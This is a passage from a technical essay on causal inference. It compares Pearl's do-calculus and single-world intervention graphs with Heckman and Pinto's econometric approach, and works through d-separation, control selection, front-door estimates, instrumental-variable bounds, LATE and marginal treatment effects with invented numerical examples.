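Both versions depend on an independence assumption that is hard to defend. In *Single World Intervention Graphs*, Richardson and Robins object that Pearl's models impose many independence assumptions that nobody could test even in principle. For example, Y(0, M(1)) is the pay a person would get without a degree but in the job they would have with one. To estimate its average from data on T, M and Y, Pearl assumes that the unobserved influences on jobs are independent of the unobserved influences on pay. No experiment could fully check this, since nobody can both have a degree and not have one. They direct the objection at Pearl, but it applies equally to Heckman and Pinto's single-link models, which also have independent error terms.

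### Splitting the treatment in two

Richardson, a statistician, and Robins, an epidemiologist, published their own solution in 2013, the same year as the exchange between Pearl and the economists. They split the treatment variable into two halves. One half, T, keeps the incoming arrows and represents the treatment people would choose. The other half, t, keeps the outgoing arrows and is a constant. Whatever the treatment affects gets a new label to show that it is now a potential outcome:

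```
          V
        ↙   ↘
   T  |  t → Y(t)
```

The vertical bar separates the two halves, and the arrow on the left goes from V to T. Richardson and Robins call the drawing a single-world intervention graph, or SWIG. The main difference from the hypothetical model is that t is a constant, while T̃ is a random variable that the analyst conditions on.

With a SWIG, an analyst can use d-separation on potential outcomes. The only path between T and Y(t) runs through V, so T and Y(t) are independent given V. Economists call this a matching condition, because it justifies comparing graduates with non-graduates of the same ability. Heckman and Pinto point out that the graph for do(t) can't show this independence, because it no longer contains T. Pearl tests for it on another graph, in which he deletes the arrows out of T but keeps those into T. Richardson and Robins show that his test and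 theirs agree whenever the treatment doesn't affect the variables the analyst holds constant. Pearl has to state that restriction separately, but a SWIG needs no extra rule because any variable the treatment affects carries a new label.

Each SWIG shows the population under one value of t, so Y(0) and Y(1) never appear in the same graph. The effect on the treated requires only T with Y(1) in one graph and T with Y(0) in another, which helps explain why researchers disagree about how to classify it. Wang and colleagues list it with the average treatment effect among the quantities that describe interventions. They reserve "counterfactual" for questions such as whether somebody who took a treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Shpitser and Pearl call the effect on the treated counterfactual, and Bareinboim and colleagues place it under imagining rather than doing.

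SWIGs also require weaker assumptions than the models of Pearl or of Heckman and Pinto. They don't need the untestable assumption that the job a person would have with a degree is independent of what the same person would earn without one. However, an analyst who makes only the weaker assumptions can't in general compute the average of Y(0, M(1)) from data, even if the treatment is perfectly randomized. The approaches support different conclusions here because they make different assumptions about unobserved variables, not because of the choice between "fix" and "do".

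Notation can still affect whether people reason correctly. Richardson and Robins used a SWIG to correct a mistake in Pearl's 2009 book about when one of Robins's methods is valid. Pearl had used a twin network, which joins a graph of the actual world to a graph of the altered one through their shared background variables. Some variables in such a network determine others exactly, so two variables can be independent without being d-separated. Richardson and Robins suspect that Pearl took an open path as proof that two variables were dependent.

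### Does the hypothetical model avoid causal rules?

Heckman and Pinto's remaining argument is that their method uses only ordinary probability, while the do-calculus needs graphical rules from outside statistics. Pearl calls the comfort of relying only on ordinary probability "illusionary and short-lived", because nobody can build the hypothetical model without a causal graph.

The numerical example shows that he is right. Suppose V is a professional licence instead of ability, and 80% of graduates and 20% of other people obtain it because of their schooling. The arrow now runs from T to V. The data could be exactly the same as before, but T̃ would have to replace T in the equation for V as well as in the equation for pay, and the average effect of a degree would be 6.0 instead of 3.0. The analyst can determine which hypothetical model to use only with causal knowledge.

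Heckman and Pinto don't really dispute this. They write that a joint distribution lacks directionality, and that the thought experiment requires information about which variables T causes. Their claim is better described as one about when causal knowledge is used. They use it to draw one altered graph and then work with ordinary probability, whereas someone applying the do-calculus returns to altered graphs at several steps.

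That can save work. In the front-door model, which the next section explains, Heckman and Pinto need only one altered graph, while their do-calculus derivation of the same formula needs five. Pearl answers that their algebraic rules for conditional independence are good for confirming a derivation but are little help in finding one, while d-separation shows every independence that the graph implies. An analyst can get both advantages by applying d-separation to the hypothetical model, which is itself a DAG. Heckman and Pinto note in a footnote to the 2013 paper that d-separation would also prove the independence results they derived by algebra.

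The more natural operation depends on the decision being studied. Pearl's example is a manufacturer who has always let the price of a product follow its cost and now considers doubling it. The old pricing rule will no longer apply, so replacing it with a constant describes the decision exactly. A government that wants to know whether a voluntary training programme helped the people who enrolled has to keep the enrolment equation, because it determines whose gains to measure.

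Heckman and Pinto also fault the do-calculus for failing to identify effects in the generalized Roy model. Pearl replies that "fix" has the same limitation. He is right, because an analyst who puts t into the pay equation learns nothing about the form of that equation or of the choice equation.

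## What can be learned from the graph alone?

An analyst can use a causal graph to choose control variables and to find out whether enough data would determine a given effect, even though the graph leaves out the size of the effects and the form of the equations. Both tasks depend on d-separation, the rule for reading independence off a graph.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. At each variable along the way, the arrows form one of three patterns:

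| Pattern | Example | Are the two ends related? | Are they related among people with the same value of the middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Degree → professional job → pay | Yes | No |
| Fork: A ← B → C | Degree ← ability → pay | Yes | No |
| Collider: A → B ← C | Pushy parents → debating club ← outgoing personality | No | Yes |

The answers assume that no other path connects the two ends. Colliders are less intuitive than chains and forks. Suppose teenagers join their school's debating club if their parents push them or if they are outgoing, and that the two are unrelated in the school as a whole. A club member whose parents didn't push must be outgoing, so the two are related among members. Looking only at winners of a debating prize would have a similar effect, because the prize is a consequence of membership.

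Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, combines the three patterns into one definition. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either of these:

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z
- a collider, provided that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z

If a set of variables Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z whatever form the equations take. If Z leaves a path open, at least some equations that fit the graph make the two variables dependent given Z. The graph has to include unobserved common causes, since researchers can't block a path by controlling for a variable they haven't measured.

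### Which variables to control for

Some of the association between a treatment T and an outcome Y may come from back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into T. Degree ← ability → pay is one. A set Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every such path and contains no descendant of T. The effect of T is then

```
P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z)
```

This is the adjustment formula. It takes the outcomes of people with treatment t in each group z, and weights the groups by their share of the whole population. In the earlier example with high and low ability, it gives $15 an hour, the average wage if everybody had a degree.

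Economists call this calculation matching or regression adjustment, and they justify it with a matching condition that the back-door criterion implies. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) sees the main difference as the graph's criterion for choosing Z.

Economists more often discuss the choice of controls as a problem of omitted variables. Suppose a degree adds β to pay and each unit of ability adds γ. If a regression leaves out ability, the slope on the degree becomes β + γδ, where δ is the difference in average ability between graduates and other people. The formula is correct, but readers can wrongly infer from it that adding a control is always safe. Heckman and Pinto point out that matching on more variables can increase bias.

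The debating club shows how. Let W be pushy parents, J an outgoing personality and X club membership:

```
     W         J
   ↙   ↘     ↙   ↘
  T      X         Y        and T → Y
```

In this invented example, half the teenagers have pushy parents, half are outgoing, and anyone with either trait joins the club. Of those with pushy parents, 80% get a degree, compared with 40% of the rest. A degree adds $3 to hourly pay and an outgoing personality adds $5.

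Graduates and non-graduates are equally outgoing, so the raw gap in pay is $3, which is the true effect. Among club members, 60% of graduates and 80% of non-graduates are outgoing, so the gap is 3 + 5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = $2. Outside the club nobody is outgoing, and the gap is $3. Three quarters of the teenagers are members, so adjusting for membership gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = $2.25 and introduces a bias of 75 cents.

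The omitted-variable formula describes the difference between the regressions with and without X, but it can't show which one gives the causal effect. A rule about timing doesn't help either. Angrist and Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* warns against "bad controls", variables that the treatment may have affected, but these teenagers joined the club before any of them went to college. Heckman and Pinto construct a larger model with a pre-treatment variable in the same position. They argue that the potential-outcomes approach makes such cases hard to analyse because it leaves out unobserved variables like W and J.

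Now suppose the club also helps its members get into college and teaches skills that employers pay for. Membership is then both a confounder and a collider. If the analyst doesn't control for it, the confounding remains, but controlling for it alone opens the path through W and J. The analyst therefore has to control for membership and either W or J, as Pearl shows with a similar graph.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, a 2022 paper by Carlos Cinelli, Andrew Forney and Pearl, works through many small graphs like these. Some of the controls in them neither remove nor create bias but change the precision of the estimate. Controlling for a variable that affects only pay usually makes the estimate more precise, while controlling for one that affects only schooling usually makes it less precise. The second kind of control can also enlarge the bias from an unmeasured confounder.

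### The three rules

The back-door criterion doesn't find every effect that the data determine. Pearl's do-calculus is more general. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do( ), and an effect is identified if the rules can turn it into an expression without any. X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and X and W may be empty:

```
Rule 1 (drop an observation)
  P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)
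  if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X

Rule 2 (replace an action with an observation)
  P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)
  if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X
  and the arrows out of Z

Rule 3 (drop an action)
  P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)
  if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X
  and the arrows into Z
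```

Rule 1 applies ordinary d-separation after an intervention has set X. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only its back-door paths. If X and W block those paths, observing Z = z is as informative about Y as setting Z to z. In Rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only paths that start with an arrow out of Z. If all of these are blocked, setting Z has no effect on Y.

Rule 3 has an exception for any member of Z that is an ancestor of W in the graph without arrows into X: the analyst must keep the arrows into it. When W is an effect of Z, observing W normally gives evidence about Z's causes, which may also affect Y. Once somebody sets Z from outside, W no longer gives evidence about those causes. Setting Z can therefore change what W implies about Y, even if Z has no effect on Y.

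The adjustment formula, P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z), follows from Rules 2 and 3. The law of total probability gives P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t)). Rule 2 replaces do(t) with t in the first factor, because Z blocks the back-door paths. Rule 3 removes do(t) from the second factor, because T doesn't affect Z.

### Completeness

When Pearl published the rules in 1995, he left open whether they were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl proved that they are, as did Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta independently. If no sequence of the rules can remove do( ) from P(y | do(x)), then two models with the same graph can produce the same observed data but different effects, so no other method can identify the effect without stronger assumptions or other data. Pearl (2012) says in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that this result settles the problem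 of nonparametric identification of causal effects.

The theorem assumes a recursive model and takes the graph and the list of measured variables as given. It doesn't show that the graph is right or that a sample is large enough. It also concerns what holds for every distribution compatible with the graph. For example, when some patients in a drug trial don't take their assigned treatment, the graph alone doesn't identify the drug's effect. It does imply upper and lower bounds, and Pearl notes that these coincide for certain distributions. Assumptions about the form of the equations can also identify an effect that the graph alone doesn't, and economists often combine such assumptions with instruments.

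Failing to derive a formula by hand doesn't prove that none exists, since another sequence of the rules might have worked. Researchers have since found algorithms that efficiently determine whether a formula exists. Hünermund and Bareinboim describe the procedure as an engine that takes the causal question, the graph and the available data, and returns either a formula or a proof that none exists under the graph's assumptions.

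Pearl's first example in 1995 shows what a graph can add to intuition. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and raise oat yields. They choose which plots to treat partly according to last year's eelworm numbers, which the researcher doesn't know. The researcher measures eelworms before treatment, after treatment, and at the end of the season, but doesn't measure the birds that eat them. Pearl derives a formula for the total effect of fumigation on yields, including any direct effects that don't involve eelworms.

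The graph also shows which unmeasured factors would prevent the effect from being estimated. If one affected both the end-of-season worm count and the yield, no formula for the treatment's effect would exist, but the original formula would still be correct if the factor instead affected the yield and the worm count just after treatment. This difference would be hard to guess without working through the graph.

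In nonparametric models, adding an arrow to a graph never helps with identification and may prevent it, because each extra arrow removes an assumption. Measuring a variable that lies between a cause and its effect never hurts identification and may help, and the best-known example is the front-door model.

### The front-door formula

An unobserved variable V affects both T and Y, so the analyst can't block the back-door path. But T affects Y only through a measured variable M, which V doesn't affect:

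```
          V
       ↙     ↘
     T → M → Y
```

Pearl's front-door criterion has three conditions. M must intercept every directed path from T to Y, no back-door path from T to M may be open, and T must block every back-door path from M to Y.

In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) describe a possible case that they credit to Hull. T = 1 if a job applicant has a criminal record, M = 1 if a background check reports one, and Y = 1, in this version, if the employer rejects the applicant. V could be a troubled youth, which makes both conviction and rejection more likely. Suppose that employers learn about records only from the check, and that the check makes mistakes at random.

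With invented numbers, half the applicants have a record. The check reports one for 80% of those who have a record and wrongly for 20% of those who don't. The share of applicants rejected is

```
E[Y | M, T] = 0.2 + 0.4M + 0.2T
```

Employers therefore reject 72% of applicants with a record and 28% of the others, a gap of 0.44. Among applicants with the same check result, the gap is 0.2. Employers can't react to a record they don't know about, so this 0.2 must come from V. The causal effect of a record works through the check. A record raises the chance of a report by 0.6, and a report raises the chance of rejection by 0.4, so the effect is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

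The do-calculus derivation for the general case starts by splitting the outcome according to M:

```
P(y | do(t)) = Σₘ P(m | do(t)) P(y | m, do(t))
             = Σₘ P(m | t) P(y | m, do(t))                       Rule 2
             = Σₘ P(m | t) P(y | do(m), do(t))                   Rule 2
             = Σₘ P(m | t) P(y | do(m))                          Rule 3
             = Σₘ P(m | t) Σₜ′ P(y | t′, do(m)) P(t′ | do(m))
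             = Σₘ P(m | t) Σₜ′ P(y | m, t′) P(t′)                Rules 2 and 3
```

The second line holds because the back-door path from T to M, T ← V → Y ← M, is blocked by the collider at Y. The third and fourth lines replace the effect of T with the effect of M, because T affects Y only through M. The fifth splits applicants by whether they really have a record, t′. In the last line, Rule 2 applies because T blocks the back-door path M ← T ← V → Y, and Rule 3 applies because M doesn't affect T.

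Heckman and Pinto derive the same formula from their hypothetical model, where T̃ replaces T as the cause of M:

```
          V
       ↙     ↘
     T         Y ← M ← T̃
```

We can picture this as a check that looks up a randomly chosen record, T̃, in place of the applicant's own. The derivation takes two lines:

```
P_H(y | T̃ = t)
  = Σₘ Σₜ′ P_H(y | m, T = t′, T̃ = t) P_H(m | T = t′, T̃ = t) P_H(T = t′ | T̃ = t)
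  = Σₘ Σₜ′ P(y | m, T = t′) P(m | T = t) P(T = t′)
```

Each factor in the second line follows from one independence in the hypothetical model:

- Y is independent of T̃ given T and M, so we can drop T̃ from the first factor.
- M is independent of T given T̃, so we can drop T from the second and use the observed relation between records and reports.
- T is independent of T̃, so the third factor is just the share of applicants with each kind of record.

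Both derivations give the same arithmetic. Half the applicants have a record, so if somebody set the check result, employers would reject 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 30% of applicants after a clean report and 70% after a bad one. If everybody had a record, 80% would get a bad report, and employers would reject 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If nobody had one, 20% would get a bad report, and employers would reject 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%, which is 24 percentage points lower.

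### Are the rules too cumbersome?

Heckman and Pinto call the do-calculus "cumbersome", and their own derivation for this model is clearly easier to follow. It requires three facts about independence, while the do-calculus derivation requires five applications of the rules. They add that the number of graphs and independence relations to search grows exponentially.

Heckman and Pinto also find a pattern in the front-door formula that works in larger models. The formula's factors depend alternately on t′, the treatment people really have, and t, the one the analyst sets. They apply the pattern to a model with three intermediate variables in a row and three unobserved confounders, and read off a formula whose five factors alternate in the same way. The pattern guarantees identification wherever it appears. They don't show that it appears in every identifiable model, so a model without it may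 still be identifiable.

The front-door model supports Pearl's reply that algebra is more useful for confirming a derivation than for finding one. The algebraic proof that M is independent of T given T̃ is short, but the analyst first has to guess that this is the fact to prove. The analyst can see the independence on the graph, because a collider at Y blocks the only path from T to M. An open path would show that the graph doesn't imply the independence, whereas a failed algebraic proof may only mean that the analyst missed a step.

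The complaint about cumbersome rules therefore applies mainly to work by hand. The efficient algorithms don't try sequences of rules, so the exponential search isn't an obstacle in practice. Pearl's point becomes more important as models grow, because nobody can guess the right facts in a model with twenty variables.

Pearl also thinks economists' habits kept them from noticing the front-door model, because someone used to the Roy model would see an unobserved confounder and conclude that identification requires restrictions on the equations. Pearl writes that the econometric literature didn't consider the problem before 2012.

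### Front-door estimates from real data

Political scientists Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin applied the formula to a job-training programme whose effect on earnings was already known from an experiment. T was signing up for the programme, M was actually enrolling, and Y was later earnings. Nobody could enrol without signing up, which simplifies the formula. The effect on those who signed up is

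```
P(M = 1 | T = 1) × (E[Y | T = 1, M = 1] − E[Y | T = 1, M = 0])
```

This is the share of people who enrolled, multiplied by the difference in earnings between them and those who signed up but did not enroll. It requires no data on people who didn't sign up, who are the most likely to differ from participants in unobserved ways.

Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, admit that the front-door assumptions don't hold for job training. For instance, someone who signs up but doesn't attend may have found work in the meantime, which would affect both M and Y. Glynn and Kashin derive formulas for the resulting bias and use them to show that a front-door estimate can still be more useful than ordinary adjustment.

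In a 2017 paper, Glynn and Kashin added a difference-in-differences step, which compares two groups to remove bias the groups share. They report that such estimates can recover the experimental result. Bellemare and colleagues describe the two results as close but not identical. Glynn and Kashin also applied the method to early in-person voting in Florida and found some evidence that it slightly increased turnout in 2008, contrary to recent claims that early voting had reduced it.

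Bellemare and colleagues chose ride-hailing because they wanted a case where the assumptions do hold. Passengers on Uber and Lyft could agree to share a car with a stranger for a lower fare (T). Whether they actually shared (M) depended on whether the app found somebody going the same way. Drivers believed such passengers tipped less (Y). The data cover 95.7 million rides in Chicago in 2019. To compare similar rides, the researchers controlled for the fare and for every combination of starting area, destination and two-hour period.

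With these controls, an ordinary regression shows that passengers who agreed to share were 6.3 percentage points less likely to tip. The front-door estimate is 0.8 points. Agreeing to share raised the chance of sharing by 0.677, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 0.0115, and the product of the two is 0.0078. The raw figures show why the estimate is so small:

| Passengers | Share who tipped |
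|---|---|
| Booked a solo ride | 20.4% |
| Agreed to share and rode alone | 9.2% |
| Agreed to share and did share | 8.6% |

The large difference in tips is between passengers who agreed to share and those who didn't, whether or not they ended up sharing. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that thriftier passengers choose the cheaper service and would have tipped less anyway. As with job training, the estimate is an effect on the treated, because nobody who booked a solo ride ended up sharing.

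The conclusion depends on the assumption that agreeing to share affects tips only through actual sharing. If choosing a budget service makes people feel that a tip is less expected, even when they get the car to themselves, the formula wrongly counts that effect as selection. Agreeing to share could also affect tips through the lower fare. The researchers control for the fare, on the grounds that passengers see it before choosing, and their overall finding holds without that control. The random element in matching is persuasive, but it doesn't support this assumption.

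### Economists' doubts

In Pearl's standard example of the front-door method, smoking leaves tar in the lungs, the tar causes cancer, and an unobserved gene may affect both smoking and cancer. Imbens cites objections from the statistician David Freedman, who argued that the gene might also affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and that nobody can accurately measure tar in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer. In *The Book of Why*, his 2018 book with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl replied that he did not object to Freedman's criticism and would defer to cancer specialists, but he still predicted that the front-door method might come to rival randomized trials.

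Imbens thinks this concedes too much. If nobody who uses the favourite example will defend its assumptions, he doubts that many credible examples exist. The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth made a similar point in 1995, writing that suitable situations were likely to be rare. When Imbens wrote, he knew of no explicit application in economics.

Imbens also compares the method with instrumental variables. Both require that one variable affect another only through a third. But a researcher can randomize an instrument, whereas Imbens says that no design can guarantee that M and Y are unconfounded. That claim is too strong, because a company could randomly decide which willing passengers share a car, and the matching algorithm in Chicago comes close to doing so. His objection is much more persuasive for variables like tar, which nobody assigns.

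The formula is sound, but it has few convincing applications, and economists have been slow to accept them. Bellemare wrote on his blog that publishing the ride-hailing paper had been "an uphill battle". He and his colleagues think the best prospects are cases where people choose T but something close to chance determines M. One of their candidates, from Hünermund and Bareinboim, is prenatal ultrasound. The scan sometimes misses an anomaly or reports one that isn't there, and an anomaly may influence the doctor's decisions only if the scan detects it.

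## Why do economists add assumptions about choice and the form of equations?

Adjustment requires the analyst to measure enough of the confounders, and the front-door formula requires a variable that lies between treatment and outcome and that the confounders don't affect. Economists often can't meet either requirement. People decide whether to go to college partly for reasons that the analyst doesn't know. Heckman and Pinto object that adjusting for measured characteristics assumes that the analyst has as much relevant information as the person who is choosing. Economists therefore look for an instrument. An instrument alone seldom determines the effect of the treatment, so they also make assumptions about how people choose or about the form of the equations.

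### The graph of the generalized Roy model

In the generalized Roy model, people take a treatment if they expect to gain more than it costs them. Heckman and Pinto write the model with an instrument Z, such as a grant, and an unobserved confounder V:

```
T ← g(Z, V, U₁)
Y ← f(T, V, U₂)
```

Z and V are independent. The graph is

```
            V
          ↙   ↘
   Z  →  T  →  Y
```

This is also the standard graph for an instrumental variable, and Pearl describes the Roy model as a version of the instrumental-variable model.

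In a Roy model, the people who take the treatment tend to gain more from it than others would. The graph doesn't show this, because it would look the same if they gained less or if everybody gained equally.

Suppose a city holds a lottery among school leavers and offers the winners a college grant. Z = 1 means that a person got the offer, T = 1 that they earned a degree, and Y = 1 that they had a well-paid job at thirty. These are invented results, as shares of each group:

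| | Degree, well paid | Degree, not well paid | No degree, well paid | No degree, not well paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer (Z = 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| No offer (Z = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The offer raises the share of people with degrees from 20% to 60%, and the share with well-paid jobs from 40% to 50%. Both differences are causal effects by Rule 2 of the do-calculus, because Z has no back-door paths. Heckman and Pinto apply the rules to this graph and find that the rules give the effects of the offer but not of the degree.

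### What the graph and the data imply together

The data still limit how large the effect of a degree can be. Suppose every school leaver got one. In the group with the offer, 40% have both a degree and a well-paid job, so at least 40% would be well paid. Another 40% have no degree, and nobody knows how they would have done with one, so the share could be as high as 80%. The group without the offer gives a wider range, from 10% to 90%. Because of the lottery, both groups are random samples of the same population, so the true share must lie in both ranges. The same reasoning works for a population without degrees:

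| Share who would be well paid | Range from the group with the offer | Range from the group without it | Values in both ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everybody had a degree | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| If nobody had a degree | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The average treatment effect is therefore at least 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 and at most 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. College could lower people's average chance of a well-paid job by as much as 10 percentage points or raise it by as much as 50.

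James Robins and the economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1989 and 1990. In 1997 Alexander Balke and Pearl found bounds that are sometimes narrower by assuming that the instrument is independent of all the potential treatments and outcomes jointly. For these data the two methods give the same range. Balke and Pearl's bounds are sharp, which means that every value in the range is consistent with both the graph and the data, so no method can narrow the range without more assumptions or more data.

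*ACE Bounds; SEMs with Equilibrium Conditions* (Richardson and Robins, 2014) extends the sharp bounds to instruments with any number of values. It also shows that the bounds remain valid if an unobserved factor affects both the instrument and the treatment, as long as that factor is independent of V. This second result is useful when nobody randomized the instrument.

### Ruling out defiers

In 1994 Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed that one further assumption determines the effect for part of the population. Let T(1) be whether a person would get a degree with the offer, and T(0) whether they would get one without it. There are four possible types of people:

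| Type | T(0) | T(1) | Share of the population if there are no defiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Compliers | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Never-takers | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Defiers | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Economists assume monotonicity, which means that T(1) is at least T(0) for everybody, so there are no defiers. The shares in the table then follow from the data. The 20% who got a degree without the offer must be always-takers, the 40% who didn't get one despite the offer must be never-takers, and everyone else is a complier.

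Imbens explains monotonicity by describing the instrument as an incentive, which people may ignore but don't respond to by doing the opposite of what it encourages. He adds that much of what economists know is also about the direction of a response. For example, they expect people to buy less of something when its price rises, though they rarely know how much less.

Since the offer is random and affects jobs only through degrees, the average outcome in the group with the offer is the average of Y(T(1)) in the whole population. In the other group it is the average of Y(T(0)). The difference between them is

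```
E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]
  = E[Y(T(1)) − Y(T(0))]
  = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) × (T(1) − T(0))]
  = P(complier) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]
    − P(defier) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | defier]
```

The last step holds because T(1) − T(0) is 1 for compliers, −1 for defiers and 0 for everybody else. Without defiers the final term disappears, and the share of compliers is the amount by which the offer raises the share of degrees. Dividing by that share gives

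```
                              E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]     0.50 − 0.40
E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]  =  ───────────────────────────  =  ───────────  =  0.25
                              E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]     0.60 − 0.20
```

This is the local average treatment effect, or LATE. A degree raises compliers' chance of a well-paid job by 25 percentage points.

Plecko, Maiti and Bareinboim derive the two halves of this effect separately in *Potential Outcomes vs. Graphical Causality*. Well-paid graduates make up 40% of the group with the offer, where they are always-takers and compliers, and 10% of the group without it, where they are only always-takers. Subtracting 10% from 40% shows that compliers who would be well paid with a degree are 30% of the population, or 75% of all compliers. A similar subtraction for people without degrees shows that 50% of compliers would be well paid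 without one.

If there are defiers, the answer can change completely. Suppose the population has these four groups:

- 10% are defiers, who would all be well paid without a degree and never with one.
- 50% are compliers, of whom 60% would be well paid with or without a degree.
- 10% are always-takers, who are all well paid.
- 30% are never-takers, none of whom is well paid.

This population produces the same eight numbers as before, but the effect on compliers is zero. The offer raises the share of well-paid people only because it keeps defiers out of college.

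Monotonicity also doesn't narrow the range for the average treatment effect in this example, because the analyst never sees an always-taker without a degree or a never-taker with one. Half of the always-takers are well paid with a degree, and a quarter of the never-takers are well paid without one. If no always-taker would have been well paid without a degree and every never-taker would have been well paid with one, the average effect is 0.50. In the opposite case it is −0.10. Richardson and Robins note that the simpler bounds are always sharp when there are no defiers. Monotonicity does determine the effect for a subgroup, but economists disagree about how useful that is.

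### Assuming a constant effect

Economists long assumed that a treatment has the same effect on everyone so that they could estimate its effect for the whole population. In a linear model, that effect is then the covariance of the instrument Z and the outcome Y divided by the covariance of Z and the treatment T, which is the 1928 formula for instrumental variables.

In the lottery data the formula again gives 0.25, but this is now the effect for the whole population. Because a person either has a well-paid job or doesn't, a constant effect means that a degree raises the chance of having one by 25 percentage points, whatever the person's unobserved traits. If the offer raises the share of graduates by 40 points, it must then raise the share of people with well-paid jobs by 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. Defiers would not change the estimate, because they would reduce both increases in the same proportion.

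However, a constant effect, where everyone gains the same amount from college, contradicts the Roy model's idea that some people choose college because they expect to gain more from it than others would. Heckman and Pinto reject the assumption for this reason.

### Choice as a threshold

The economists' alternative is to restrict the choice equation. Suppose the grant reduces the cost of college by an amount that doesn't depend on V. The Roy model's rule for choosing then separates into two parts, one for the incentive and one for the person:

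```
T = 1 if ζ(Z) ≥ φ(V), and T = 0 otherwise
```

Here ζ(Z) is the strength of the incentive and φ(V) is the person's reluctance to go to college. Economists call this rule separable because Z and V appear in different terms. We can replace reluctance with a rank R, which runs evenly from 0 for the most willing person to 1 for the most reluctant. Writing p(Z) for the share of people who get a degree at incentive Z, the rule becomes

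```
T = 1 if p(Z) ≥ R, and T = 0 otherwise
```

In the lottery data, p(0) = 0.2 and p(1) = 0.6. Always-takers have ranks up to 0.2, compliers have ranks between 0.2 and 0.6, and never-takers have ranks above 0.6.

A threshold rule implies monotonicity, because a stronger incentive can only bring more people in. Vytlacil (2002), in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models*, proved that monotonicity also implies that some threshold rule describes people's choices, provided the instrument is independent of the potential treatments and outcomes. This is because, under monotonicity, everyone who takes the treatment at a weak incentive also takes it at a stronger one, so we can line people up by the weakest incentive that would persuade them.

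The theorem shows that Imbens and Angrist's assumption and the economists' separable choice equation are the same assumption in different notation, so using the first doesn't mean assuming less about behaviour. The choice equation requires only that the grant move everyone in the same direction. People don't have to calculate costs and benefits, and the grant can be worth more to some than to others.

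Heckman and Pinto accept the equivalence but argue that the threshold version is more useful, because it contains an explicit variable for unobserved reluctance. Among people with the same R, only the instrument determines who gets the treatment, so there is no confounding left. R therefore does the job of V, which may consist of many traits, with a single number. It also leads to a new quantity, the marginal treatment effect:

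```
MTE(r) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = r]
```

The marginal treatment effect, MTE(r), is the average effect for people with a given degree of reluctance, r. Suppose the city offers grants of many sizes, and a slightly larger grant raises the share of graduates from 40% to 41% and the share of well-paid people by 0.2 percentage points. Only people with ranks between 0.40 and 0.41 changed their minds, so the average effect on them is 0.2 / 1 = 0.20. With a continuous instrument, MTE(r) is the slope of E[Y | p(Z) = p] at p = r. Heckman and Vytlacil call this method local instrumental variables.

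Other treatment effects are weighted averages of the marginal effect. Three possible curves for the marginal effect show how much these averages can differ. All three fit the lottery data without any defiers: one falls, MTE(r) = 0.45 − 0.5r, one is flat at 0.25, and one rises, MTE(r) = 0.05 + 0.5r. Half of the school leavers get the offer.

| Effect | Weight on people with rank r | Falling curve | Flat curve | Rising curve |
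|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | The same for every r | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Effect on the treated | Proportional to the chance that p(Z) is at least r | 0.325 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| Effect on the untreated | Proportional to the chance that p(Z) is below r | 0.117 | 0.250 | 0.383 |
| Local average treatment effect | The same for r between 0.2 and 0.6, zero for other people | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

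The falling curve matches the Roy model, since the people most willing to go to college gain the most. With the rising curve, the people least willing to go would gain the most. A single yes-or-no offer isn't enough to tell which curve is right. When the instrument has many values, the standard instrumental-variable estimate is also a weighted average of the marginal effects, but its weights depend on how the instrument varies. Two researchers who study the same treatment with different instruments can therefore get different answers even if neither made a mistake.

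If the grants ranged from so small that nobody went to college to so large that everybody did, the analyst could trace the whole curve and calculate the average treatment effect. Real instruments seldom vary that much, and when they don't, Heckman and Vytlacil's method gives bounds on this average, whose width depends on how far p(Z) varies. The threshold rule identifies effects only for the people whose choices the instrument changes, which qualifies Heckman and Pinto's statement that standard econometric tools can identify the generalized Roy model. To identify effects for everybody else, the analyst needs further assumptions, such as a particular shape for the curve.

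### Control functions and restrictions on the errors

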